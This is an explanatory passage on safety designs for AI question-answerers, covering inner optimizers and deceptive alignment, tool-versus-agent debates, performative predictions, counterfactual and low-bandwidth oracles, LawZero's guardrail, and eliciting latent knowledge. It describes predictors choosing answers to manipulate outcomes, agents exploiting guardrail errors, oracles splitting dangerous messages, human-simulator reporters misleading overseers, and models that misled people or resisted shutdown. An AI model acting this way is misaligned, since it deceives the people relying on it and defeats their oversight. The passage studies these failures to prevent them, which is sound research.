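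The objective a system learns can differ from the one used to train it. Suppose developers reward a system for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The system may learn to look for doors or for red things, since either earns full reward in training. In a new maze with a blue door and some red furniture, a system that learned to look for red things will navigate skilfully to the furniture.

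Training might favour an inner search because it copes with variety. The 2019 paper has a simple model of this. There are N kinds of situation, each needing its own solution, and training has a total amount P of optimizing effort to spend. Building an inner search of strength x uses up f(x) of that effort, and what remains is spread across the N situations. The effort that reaches each situation is:

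(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of dam, the best value of x is 5, and the inner search contributes 5 out of a total of about 1,002. With 100 kinds, the best value is 50, and the search contributes 50 out of 125. Its share grows because ready-made rules have to be divided among all the dams, while the search works in full on each one. According to the paper, the model makes many questionable assumptions.

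A search procedure is also a compact way to store complicated behaviour, and training tends to produce compact solutions. Describing every turn through one long maze may take more space than describing a method for solving any maze. A network that predicts people also has to represent planning, because people plan, and it could use the same mechanism to make its own plans. These arguments apply especially strongly to a question-answerer trained on most of what humans have written, because its task would be extremely varied and would often involve predicting people.

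By 2023 Hubinger and his new co-authors accepted that any competent predictor will search internally to some extent, because it cannot model the whole world in equal detail and has to choose what to concentrate on. The danger depends on what the search is for. Searching for the part of the embankment most worth modelling affects only the system's own calculation, but the engineers fear that it will search for the answer most likely to keep inspectors away.

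Several kinds of system would do well in training. One only makes predictions. Another pursues long-run accuracy and will give some inaccurate answers to improve it. A third has an unrelated goal and predicts well only to avoid being changed by training, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that training is more likely to produce an honest predictor than an honest agent. Both need a good world model. The added instruction "predict the next observation" is about as short as the simplest long-term goal, so a bias towards simplicity gives deception little advantage. An instruction such as "do what people want" takes much more to specify, so a simpler goal is more likely to replace it. The paper concludes that prediction is the easiest case its authors know of for avoiding deception, though they would still want tools for inspecting the model's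 internals.

LawZero replies that a randomly initialised network has no coherent goals, and neither does the ideal predictor that training aims for, so goals would have to appear in between. Bengio and colleagues argue that an inner optimizer with a harmful goal would need to make many coordinated errors, which the training loss penalises, and that nothing in the training signal rewards the harm. They use this argument to derive a bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor. Their design also keeps no memory between questions, and the 2019 paper expected such memory to make inner optimizers easier to form. They acknowledge that an optimizer hidden inside the network could still give sensible explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

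The evidence is thin on both sides. The 2019 paper offered theory instead of examples, partly because nobody had a precise, general definition for recognising an optimizer. Later experiments in which language models misled people or resisted shutdown are evidence that present training methods can produce goal-like behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about a system trained only for accuracy on fixed data, which is what the engineers would be relying on.

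### Tool AI and the reach of an answer

The claim that answers have little effect on the world was central to a 2012 dispute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute, where Yudkowsky worked, neglected the difference between tools and agents. His main example, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which he said is far better than he is at planning routes but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, conceded that the institute had not answered the point about tools clearly in writing.

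Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps can show just a route and a travel time because its designers know beforehand what drivers care about. A very powerful planner would propose plans with countless consequences, and somebody has to decide which ones to show the user. Suppose a planner recommends injecting a sealant into a cracked embankment and lists the cost, the duration and the effect on the crack. If the sealant would also poison wells, the planner may not list that unless it has been told that people care about drinking water. Choosing what to show requires a good model of what people value, and getting such a model is much of what makes it hard to build a safe agent. If the planner also words its summary by predicting how the user will react, it is choosing outputs for their effects, and informing people becomes hard to distinguish from manipulating them.

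Some readers replied that Yudkowsky had picked an unusually powerful and dangerous kind of tool, one that searches through all possible plans, and that most tools are nothing like it. A question-answerer is one of the safer tools they had in mind if a person names both the plan and the consequence. For example, an engineer asks, "If we inject this sealant, will the wells be safe to drink from?" and the system estimates a probability. It doesn't search for a plan or choose which consequences to report. The drawback is that the engineer has to think to ask about the wells.

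The dispute depends partly on whether the AI itself searches for the best action. Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a planner that does this and then explains its choice, but weaker against a system that only predicts. However, people will be tempted to turn the predictor into a planner.

### Turning a question-answerer into an agent

A user can ask directly for a plan. If the user wants to flood the town, an honest answer to "Which gate should I jam?" will help them do it. LawZero would have a second copy of the system check such requests, much as the guardrail checks an agent's actions. This filter can miss a harmful request if the system fails to predict what people might do with the answer.

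A programmer can also write a short loop around the question-answerer. The program lists some possible actions, asks for the probability that each will achieve a goal, carries out the best one, and starts again with the new gauge readings. At the dam, the answers might be:

| Action | Chance that the dam survives | Chance that the release drowns someone |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the gates alone | 70% | 0% |
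| Lower the reservoir over four days | 85% | 1% |
| Open the gates fully tonight | 97% | 20% |

Suppose a program uses a question-answerer to choose its actions. If its only goal is to save a dam, it will open the gates fully. If the programmer adds a rule against any action with more than a 2% chance of drowning someone, it will lower the reservoir over four days. The question-answerer is the same in both cases, and all its answers may be honest. The combined system is an agent because the program adds a goal and a set of available actions to the question-answerer's intelligence.

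Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalled that critics had seen the ease of turning a predictor into an agent as a flaw in Bengio's plan. Bengio now intends to use it. He said that he had overemphasized the lack of agency when presenting the idea. After the guardrail, he said, the next stage of the research is an agent built by asking the predictor which actions would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. One advantage of such an agent is that its goal is written in program code that people can read.

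However, a program that searches through many actions is likely to find some that the predictor mistakenly judges safe. Suppose the guardrail wrongly clears one harmful plan in 1,000. An engineer who proposes a handful of plans will probably never encounter the error, but a program that tries 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass. A separately trained agent could learn where the errors are, as people learn to write prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions. Bengio accepts that a determined adversary can defeat any imperfect guardrail. He proposes that the system also estimate how reliable its own probabilities are and reject any plan for which they are unreliable. He would also train the planning and checking parts together so that the planning part never learns to exploit the checker's errors.

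This work is at an early stage. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he hadn't talked about it much, and the formal safety argument that he and his colleagues published covers only the predictor, explicitly leaving out agents built on top of it. The separation also holds only while developers keep the loop's results out of training. If they start rewarding the predictor for how well the agent does, its score will again depend on consequences.

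### Whether agents will outcompete tools

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, has argued that tools, which only answer questions, will lose to agents, which can act, even if tools are safer. His economic argument is that a person who reads and approves every recommendation is slow and expensive, so a business that removes the person will beat one that does not. In high-speed share trading, for example, programs react within milliseconds, too fast for a human adviser to compete. He also argues that agents should become more capable than tools because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, and learn from what happens.

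Bengio agrees about demand, saying on 80,000 Hours that the world "is demanding and building" agents with goals. But he disagrees that a predictor must fall behind in knowledge, because he distinguishes between making the best prediction from the available evidence and deciding which new evidence to collect. A good predictor can help with that decision by estimating an experiment's information gain, the amount it is expected to reduce uncertainty.

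The engineers could use this to decide where to drill. A 30% chance of a crack amounts to 0.88 bits of uncertainty. A borehole certain to reveal any crack would remove all of it. If a cheaper borehole would reveal only half of all cracks and never give a false alarm, the expected gain is 0.31 bits. The engineers can compare these gains with the costs and do the drilling themselves, so the system never has to act. It also won't try to persuade them to drill. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that when two theories fit the past data equally well, their system averages over both and does not try to find out which is right. An agent that ran its own tests might learn faster, but it would be running tests that nobody had approved.

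Another weakness is a lack of practical skill. Wiblin observed that a year or two earlier, AI models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and needed a lot of extra training to act usefully. Bengio replied that a predictor could learn such skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without trial and error of its own. That is plausible, but no one has yet shown that it works as well as practice.

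*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that, up to the level of the best humans, a predictor needn't be far behind an agent, because it can obtain plans by predicting people who plan. Beyond that level, it cannot keep up. It may also waste capacity on details such as an author's choice of synonyms. When it works through a long problem in writing, it will divide the work as a human would, even though its strengths are different, and the paper describes this as a serious handicap.

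The history of language models gives some support to both sides. Systems trained on text had very broad knowledge before anyone could make them act competently, which counts against the idea that a system needs goals to become capable. But companies then spent heavily on turning those systems into agents, which supports the economic argument.

The pressure is weaker for some uses. Reservoir gates move over hours, so the dam's owner loses little by having an engineer read each forecast. A guardrail doesn't have to compete with agents, since a company would run it alongside one. Wiblin estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing cost. Bengio thinks the guardrail could be smaller than the agent, because it only has to predict harm, but he warns that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find a way past it.

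## Answers that change what they predict

People who hear a forecast may act on it in ways that change the outcome. If a newspaper announces that a bank will probably fail, readers withdraw their money, which makes the failure more likely. If a dam's engineers hear that it will probably fail, they lower the reservoir and reduce the risk. Machine-learning researchers call such a forecast a performative prediction. Fornasiere and colleagues note that other fields had already found the effect under other names, such as self-fulfilling prophecies in sociology and reflexivity in economics.

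Answers that change what they predict cause trouble even for a system that aims only for accuracy. A myopic predictor, which tries only to make its current answer accurate, would not lie to make a later forecast easier, but it might still choose its current answer for its effect on the outcome it is predicting.

### How accuracy can favour a wrong answer

Suppose a newspaper's system announces a probability q that a bank will fail this month, and the readers' reaction makes the true probability

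0.1 + 0.8q

If the system announces 20%, the true probability becomes 26%, so the announcement is wrong once people read it. Only 50% stays correct, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Such a value is called a fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use fixed points as their standard of honesty in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, because a fixed point still matches the forecaster's own estimate after it is announced.

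| Announced probability | True probability afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The one consistent answer has the highest expected error of any answer. A system that minimizes its error after the announcement will answer 0% or 100%, although both are wrong by ten percentage points. The two answers get the same score, but the bank has a 10% chance of failing after the first and a 90% chance after the second.

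As with an ordinary forecast, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where q is the system's answer and p is the true probability. But p now depends on q, so the system can change the first term as well. For an answer of 50%, the two terms are 0.25 and 0, while for an answer of 0% they are 0.09 and 0.01. The system therefore answers 0%, which is slightly inaccurate but makes the outcome easier to predict.

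The problem also arises when readers react less strongly. Suppose the true probability is 0.24 + 0.2q, so that the announcement has a quarter of the influence and the consistent answer is 30%. Announcing 23.3% now gives the lowest expected error and makes the true probability 28.7%. No one could detect an error of that size from a single forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest report scores best when forecasts have no influence. For every such rule, there are cases where the best-scoring announcement differs from the only consistent one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring announcement is almost never consistent. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and a squared-error score. The distance between the announced probabilities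 and the true ones averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases.

A system trained only on old records receives no reward for influencing anything, so it isn't obvious that it would behave this way. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways it could. The system might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Developers or the market might keep whichever systems were most accurate in use. A system might also learn from historical data to seek a good score, then exploit its influence once people start to read its answers. Hudson does not show that any of these has occurred.

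### Several consistent answers, or none

Oesterheld and colleagues have their own bank-run example, in which the true probability is

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

This has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper announces 10%, most depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 10%. If it announces 90%, they panic and the probability is 90%. Both forecasts are honest and correct, and both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to choose the calm month over the panic. A system that only minimized its expected error would instead announce 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely and lowers the expected error to 0.054.

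Other cases have no consistent answer. Suppose the engineers will lower the reservoir if the stated chance of failure is above 20%. The dam has a 30% chance of failing if they leave the water where it is and a 2% chance if they lower it. An answer of 20% or less is too low, because the engineers then do nothing and the true chance is 30%, while any higher answer is too high, because they lower the water and the true chance is 2%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise.

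The sharp threshold causes the difficulty at the dam. If the probability of an event changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one consistent answer exists. For example, if the engineers lowered the reservoir with a probability equal to the stated chance of failure, an answer of 23.4% would be consistent.

### Grading only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs for a system of unlimited intelligence that seeks reward. They assume that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

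1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as whether the bank fails this month.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random process occasionally hides it from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and the operators shut it down. Only then do people read the answer.

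The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen if the answer stays unread. It gains nothing from an answer that manipulates its readers. In ordinary training, this means the operators hide the answer whenever they will use the outcome as a training example.

Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody reads the forecast, and the oracle reports 20%. The newspaper usually prints the forecast, which raises the true probability to 26%. The forecast is accurate for a month in which no forecast is published, so readers who want to know about the actual month have to work out the effect of publication themselves.

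Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, each company made a fixed profit. If investors saw it, the company made 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a fixed profit of 6 would make 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct for that company, but this training never rewards it.

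For warnings, the useful answer is often the one that assumes nobody will read it. At the dam, that answer would be 30%, the chance of failure if the engineers hear nothing and do nothing. They need that figure to decide whether to act. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about forecasts of risks, which people hope to prove wrong by acting on them. It describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model the system uses for planning. The operators then don't have to hide real answers, but they depend on how well the system models a situation that never occurs.

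In the original design, the operators have to erase some forecasts. If they erase one answer in a hundred, they will eventually erase an urgent warning, and they get only one graded answer for every hundred questions. After an erasure, they mustn't put the question to a second oracle, because the first could then predict what people will do with the second one's answer. The oracle also predicts what happens when its answer is erased, so if a missing forecast makes the engineers more careful than usual, its answer will reflect that.

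The automatic grader also limits which questions the engineers can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure. The engineers could ask about next week's drain flow, but not about a crack that no instrument will ever detect.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks an answer from a list that people have already judged safe. People read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards. If it has to pick which of eleven companies' shares will rise most this week, it might get 1 for naming the best performer, 0.8 for the third best and 0 for the worst. The reward has to cover only the next answer, because otherwise the oracle could give a series of harmless answers that add up to a dangerous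 message.

The short list prevents elaborate persuasion, but it doesn't remove the incentive in the bank example. An oracle that could say only 0%, 50% or 100% would still avoid 50%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. Asking which of eight places in the embankment to drill meets this condition, because naming a place doesn't move the crack, but asking which of eight banks will fail next may not, because naming a bank may be enough to make it fail.

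This design can handle questions that have no measurable answer. For example, a funder who wants to know which research project is most promising could fund the one the oracle names and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out in the funder's judgement, which can be entirely subjective. But this rewards the oracle for consequences and for human approval, the two signals that LawZero tries to keep out of training. The design relies on the list to keep the resulting system harmless.

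The list also limits how much people can learn. A choice among 32 answers carries five bits of information. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits, so the operators might ask each of two oracles for half of the answer. If they can't check the first half before they ask for the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

### Changing the score or the training step

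Oesterheld and colleagues investigated whether another scoring rule would make the consistent answer score best. For yes-or-no questions, they can bring the best-scoring answer as close to consistency as they like if they know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But their rules make accuracy enormously more valuable at some probabilities than at others, and they prove that every rule with the same guarantee does this. A client might have to pay a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. A network trained with such a rule could become much worse at forecasts near one half.

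With three possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When a yes-or-no question has several consistent answers, the new rules favour either the highest or the lowest, so whoever chooses the rule also chooses between the calm month and the panic. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a model of yes-or-no forecasts that also includes audits.

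Boeken and colleagues instead remove the part of the score that the system can exploit. If the score contains only the mismatch, (q − p)², then in the first bank example the penalty is 0 for announcing 50% and 0.01 for announcing 0%. But p is unknown, so people have to estimate it from repeated outcomes. They need at least two for every set of conditions that occurs, and a single dam provides only one. All consistent answers have a mismatch of zero, so this score doesn't favor one over another.

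Another approach keeps the same score but changes what training takes into account. Suppose the system currently announces 40% in the first bank example, which makes the true probability 42%. If training treats the 42% as fixed, it raises the announcement slightly, towards 42%. If training also includes the announcement's effect on the bank, it lowers the announcement towards 0%, because that reduces the error. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures that treat the probability as fixed lead to consistent answers under suitable conditions.

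If a newspaper could measure the true probability each month, it could use the simplest such procedure by announcing the previous month's value. Starting from 20%, it would announce 26%, then 30.8%, and about 47% after ten updates, with forecasts that were too low along the way. In the example with three consistent answers, a start below 60% leads to 10% and a start above 60% leads to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this procedure safer than having a system pick the outcome that gives it a better score, but what happens to the depositors still depends on where the procedure happens to start.

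### Forecasts for each possible response

The engineers could avoid the problem at the dam by asking how likely it is to fail if they leave the reservoir alone, and how likely if they lower it. The answers, 30% and 2%, don't depend on what the engineers decide after hearing them. Boeken and colleagues show that such conditional forecasts have exactly one correct answer when the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed responses. Climate scientists already publish conditional forecasts of temperature under different levels of pollution.

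The list of responses must be detailed enough. Hudson describes a professor who asks about several restaurants but not about the dishes, so a forecast that the professor won't enjoy the meal can still influence the outcome by leading the professor to order a cheap dish. More detail means many more possible actions, but Hudson shows how to find the best one by repeatedly splitting the set in half, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million actions. For the bank, the relevant response is the combined behaviour of thousands of depositors, which nobody can list in full or control.

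Conditional forecasts also give the system a new way to manipulate decisions. Boeken and colleagues adapt a 2010 example from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose repair A has a 50% chance of working and repair B has a 25% chance, and the engineers will choose whichever the system rates higher. If the system reports honestly, they choose A and its expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports only a 20% chance for A, they choose B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected error falls to 0.19. Because nobody tries repair A, nobody discovers that its forecast was false. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent such behaviour in general.

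One solution is to reward the system according to how well the outcome suits the engineers. But they would have to write down everything they value, and the reward would encourage the system to pursue an outcome, which a question-answerer is supposed to avoid. Another solution is to choose an action at random from time to time, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. But as Hudson notes, people will not commit to taking a terrible action, even rarely.

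Hudson's own solution uses two or more systems and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the outcome easier to predict raises all the scores equally, so no system gains from it. Suppose two systems both report that repair A has a 20% chance of working, and the engineers believe the more favourable forecast for each repair. If one system switches to the honest 50%, the engineers choose A. The honest system then has an expected error of 0.25 and the other has 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09. Hudson proves that the engineers choose the best action and receive an honest forecast for it. No other kind of rule can achieve this without favouring particular outcomes.

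Hudson tested the idea in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let training exploit the effect of forecasts on the decision. Without competition, the systems became more accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions soon fell sharply and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Accuracy and results both kept rising when the systems competed. Competition also removed manipulative behaviour that a system had already learned. The version with two differing predictions removed it faster than training in which forecasts had no influence.

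The proofs assume that all the systems have the same true probabilities, and the experiments are small. The basic version also gives the systems little incentive to be accurate about actions that nobody will take, so an engineer who asks how bad the rejected repair would have been may get a poor answer.

### LawZero's hypothetical questions

LawZero has a separate program choose the answer. In the version that Fornasiere and colleagues described in March 2026, training includes only questions of the form "If you were to output q, how probable is Y?", for different values of q. In the first bank example, the correct replies for outputs of 0%, 50% and 100% are 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Each question already specifies the output, so the predictor can't choose one that makes the bank easier to predict.

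Bengio and colleagues turned this into Requirement 3.28 of their July 2026 paper. The predictor must learn to answer questions that contain an intervention, which they write with the operator "do". Normally, if a well-informed system announced a 90% chance of failure, people would infer that the bank was already in trouble. An intervention rules out that inference, because the question sets the announcement to 90%. The announcement can change the predictor's estimates of what happens next, but not its estimates of the bank's past. To teach this, they suggest setting up small cases in which a forecast affects the result and adding those results to the data.

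The requirement also bars any training signal from flowing back through the announced answer into the predictor. Training may use an imagined run that follows an announcement, but it may not adjust the predictor to produce announcements with more convenient effects. The restriction resembles treating the 42% as fixed when the system announces 40%.

The outer program then looks for an answer that satisfies Definition 3.41:

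q = Q(Y | do(announced answer = q))

Here Q is the predictor's probability. In the first bank example, the program would try several values, find that 50% is the only one the predictor would still give if that value were published, and release it. Readers would get a forecast that stays correct after publication, which a counterfactual oracle can't give them. However, the program has to query the predictor many times to answer one question, and the result is only as good as the predictor's model of how people react.

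Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering these hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem. The newspaper may never have announced a 90% chance of failure for a bank like this one, so there may be no record of what happens next. If the predictor wrongly predicts that depositors will ignore the forecast, it will answer 20% for every value of q. The program will release 20% as consistent, but the true probability will be 26%. Definition 3.41 also deals with only one question at a time. If two newspapers use separate systems, each announcement may make the other's forecast inaccurate, and Bengio and colleagues leave interacting predictors to future work.

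When no consistent answer exists, the program can release one with the smallest mismatch. If it answers 20% at the dam, the engineers do nothing and the chance of failure is 30%, so the answer is wrong by 10 points. If it answers 21%, they lower the reservoir and the chance falls to 2%, so the answer is wrong by 19 points. The rule would select 20% and leave the town in danger. The guardrail might not block this answer, because it compares the harm from an answer with the harm from withholding it, and the engineers would do nothing in either case. They would be better off asking for two conditional forecasts, one for lowering the reservoir and one for doing nothing.

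When several answers are consistent, someone has to write a rule for choosing one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as taking the answer that commits to the least about the future. In the example with three consistent answers, that would presumably be 60%, the least certain, and the bank would probably fail. Bengio and colleagues allow the program to use explicit, audited criteria, including a preference for the safer answer, which would be 10%. That answer is chosen for its consequences, because it saves the bank, but the preference is in program code that auditors can read, and the predictor has no part in it.

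The people who write and approve that code therefore decide which self-fulfilling forecast comes true. Few would object to saving a bank, but an election could also have two opposite self-fulfilling forecasts if voters tend to abandon a candidate who is given little chance of winning. If neither forecast is safer, the rule for choosing between them may help decide who wins. The program could withhold its answer or publish both forecasts with an explanation, though voters might react to that too.

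## Reporting what the model predicts or what a person would believe

Even if the system at the dam has no goals and its answers can't affect the crack, those answers may differ from what its world model predicts, because the reporter learned from examples that people labelled. The reporter can match those labels by reporting either what the world model predicts (a direct translator) or what a person would believe (a human simulator). The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is how to get the direct translator.

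### Two reporters at the dam

Suppose the drain readings contain a faint pattern, spread over thousands of entries, that rarely appears unless an embankment has cracked inside. No engineer would notice the pattern, but the world model has learned it and assigns a 90% probability to a crack. An engineer asks, "Is there a crack inside the embankment?"

A direct translator finds whatever in the world model corresponds to a crack, reads its value and puts it into words, answering, "Yes, very probably." A human simulator ignores that value and works out what an engineer would conclude from looking at the readings and pictures, so it answers, "No." The engineer would have said the same, so the answer raises no suspicion.

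| Question | What inspectors believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the gate open on Tuesday? The camera shows it open. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there water on the outer face? A picture shows a wet patch. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the reservoir above its limit? The gauge has jammed at a low reading. | No | Yes | No |
| Is there a crack inside? Nothing visible suggests one. | No | Yes | No |

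If the engineers train only on questions like those about the gate and the wet patch, both reporters get a perfect score. Their answers differ only when a person's best guess differs from the world model's. Sometimes the person is right, and the human simulator gives the better answer. But the engineers want to use the system for questions where its world model is more accurate than their own guesses, and there a human simulator only repeats what they already think.

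The human simulator is a procedure for answering questions that training may select simply because it reproduces the labels, with no motive to deceive anyone. Asking it whether it is honest doesn't help. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, such a system works out what the person asking is most likely to believe and says yes.

Better instruments can settle particular questions. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. After that, people could have graded an answer about its position. But more data is not always enough. In another example, a drone sends its operator the laser measurements it uses to navigate, but the operator cannot make out any shapes in them. The engineers at the dam are in the same position as the operator, since they already have every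 reading that reveals the crack.

### The vault and the diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduced the direct translator and the human simulator with a story about a vault. An AI system runs a building full of sensors and devices that protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the devices. The system chooses its actions as follows:

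1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good.

Some sequences stop the thief, while others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage looks just as good. In Astral Codex Ten's version, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Suppose the best real defence has a 97% chance of leaving the diamond in view, while the photograph is certain to show a diamond. A search for the best footage will select the photograph. This makes the vault a harder case than the dam, because nothing selects the dam's cracks for being invisible.

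To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider attaching a reporter to it and asking whether the diamond is still in the room. To get reliable labels, they would let a weaker AI run the vault, so that the people watching could easily spot any tampering. They hope the reporter would keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

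To see what the reporter might learn, they describe both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets, networks of quantities with probabilities for how each depends on others. The predictor's net might contain an entry for what is at each point in space. The person's net might have a single entry for the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". A direct translator searches the points for the diamond, then picks whichever of the person's descriptions fits. A human simulator copies only the footage and the actions into the person's net and fills in the rest by reasoning as the person would, so when a photograph covers the lens, it concludes that the diamond is safe.

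Both reporters answer the easy training questions correctly, so they have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious reason why training should find one rather than the other. If training finds the human simulator, the owner is no safer than before, because a plan that fools the camera will also get a reassuring answer from the reporter.

Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the system understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the system knows it is wrong. The clearest sign that the system knows is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while reporting that the event didn't happen. At the dam, a reporter would meet this test if it said there was no crack while the world model predicted a rise in drain flow that only a crack would cause. They call this the "narrow" version of the problem. It leaves out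 borderline cases and subtler harms, such as an advertisement that slowly changes a person's values without the person noticing.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a plausible, coherent situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to defeat the proposal, even if it is unlikely. The report uses this strict standard out of concern that methods suited to human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, without enough warning to develop new ones. A proposal must therefore rule out the human simulator, but the report doesn't estimate how often training would produce one.

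### What predictable mistakes cost

So far, every label has been correct. Now suppose inspectors label 10,000 yes-or-no questions about the dam, and 200 of the questions are about the water level while a gauge was jammed at a low reading. The inspectors trust the gauge and label all 200 wrongly. The world model gets the level right because the camera shows water higher up the embankment.

The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels. The direct translator matches 9,800, and training penalises it for the 200 questions that it got right and the inspectors got wrong.

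Training doesn't depend only on the number of matches, since it may also lean towards simpler rules. One way to weigh simplicity against accuracy is to count the bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to write down a rule and a list of the labels it gets wrong. The shortest total wins. There are about 2¹⁴⁰⁹ ways to choose 200 questions out of 10,000, so the direct translator's list of exceptions takes:

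log₂(10,000 choose 200) ≈ 1,409 bits

Listing the wrong labels takes about seven bits for each one, and the human simulator doesn't need this list. The logarithmic loss gives nearly the same figure. If the direct translator assigns 98% to each of its answers, to allow for the mismatches, its total loss is 200 × 3.91 + 9,800 × 0.0202, or about 980 nats, which is about 1,414 bits.

The direct translator can still score better than the human simulator if its rule is more than about 1,400 bits shorter. No one knows the true lengths, but there are reasons to expect either rule to be the shorter one.

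| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter has to build its own model of human reasoning | 3,000 + 1,409 = 4,409 bits | 5,000 bits | Direct translator |
| The world model already predicts people well | 10,000 + 1,409 = 11,409 bits | 1,000 bits | Human simulator |

The rule lengths in the first row are invented, and those in the second come from an illustration Christiano gave in 2021. He reasoned that a good world model already contains people, so a human simulator only has to point to the part that predicts what the labeller will write. A direct translator needs rules that connect the model's contents to the meanings of ordinary words. With these lengths, the human simulator would be 9,000 bits ahead even if every label were correct.

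The 1,400 bits also depend on the mistakes being predictable. If the 200 errors were random, the human simulator couldn't predict them either, and both reporters would need the same list.

When mistakes are predictable, however, the direct translator may not need the whole list. A reporter could translate honestly except when the gauge has not moved for six hours, and then repeat the gauge reading. If writing down that exception took 100 bits, this patched translator would match every label using far fewer bits than the list. It would answer dishonestly about the water level while the gauge was jammed, but it could still tell the engineers about the crack. The danger grows with the variety of mistakes, because each kind needs its own patch. If the human simulator's rule is 2,000 bits longer than the direct translator's and each patch takes 100 bits, the human simulator is shorter than the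 patched translator once there are more than 20 kinds of mistake.

Free-form answers create another difficulty, which one reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out. Many sentences can express the same correct answer, and a system trained to imitate has to pick the one the labeller would use. If every answer has two equally good wordings and the inspectors choose between them by habit, the direct translator may need an extra bit for each label, or 10,000 bits in all. That is about seven times as many as the jammed gauge required, even though the inspectors made no mistakes. In reply, Christiano suggested penalising only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, which would make the wording irrelevant.

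Christiano and colleagues thought data errors were probably easier to handle than the choice between reporters that fit perfect data. If training favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect, it will also do so when there are few enough errors. Suppose the direct translator's rule is 500 bits shorter. By the same calculation, training would still favour it with about 56 wrong labels out of 10,000. Christiano and colleagues use a more cautious standard, under which, if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is clearly safe because the examples will probably contain no errors. If training needed a billion examples, the same standard would allow fewer than one error in a billion.

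### The impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues turned the argument into theorems about causal influence diagrams. In their diagrams, circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for the system's decisions and diamonds for the score that training tries to raise. Applied to the dam, the diagram has these arrows:

- from the crack to the drain readings, because a crack changes the flow
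- from the readings to the system's answer, and also to the evaluator's judgement
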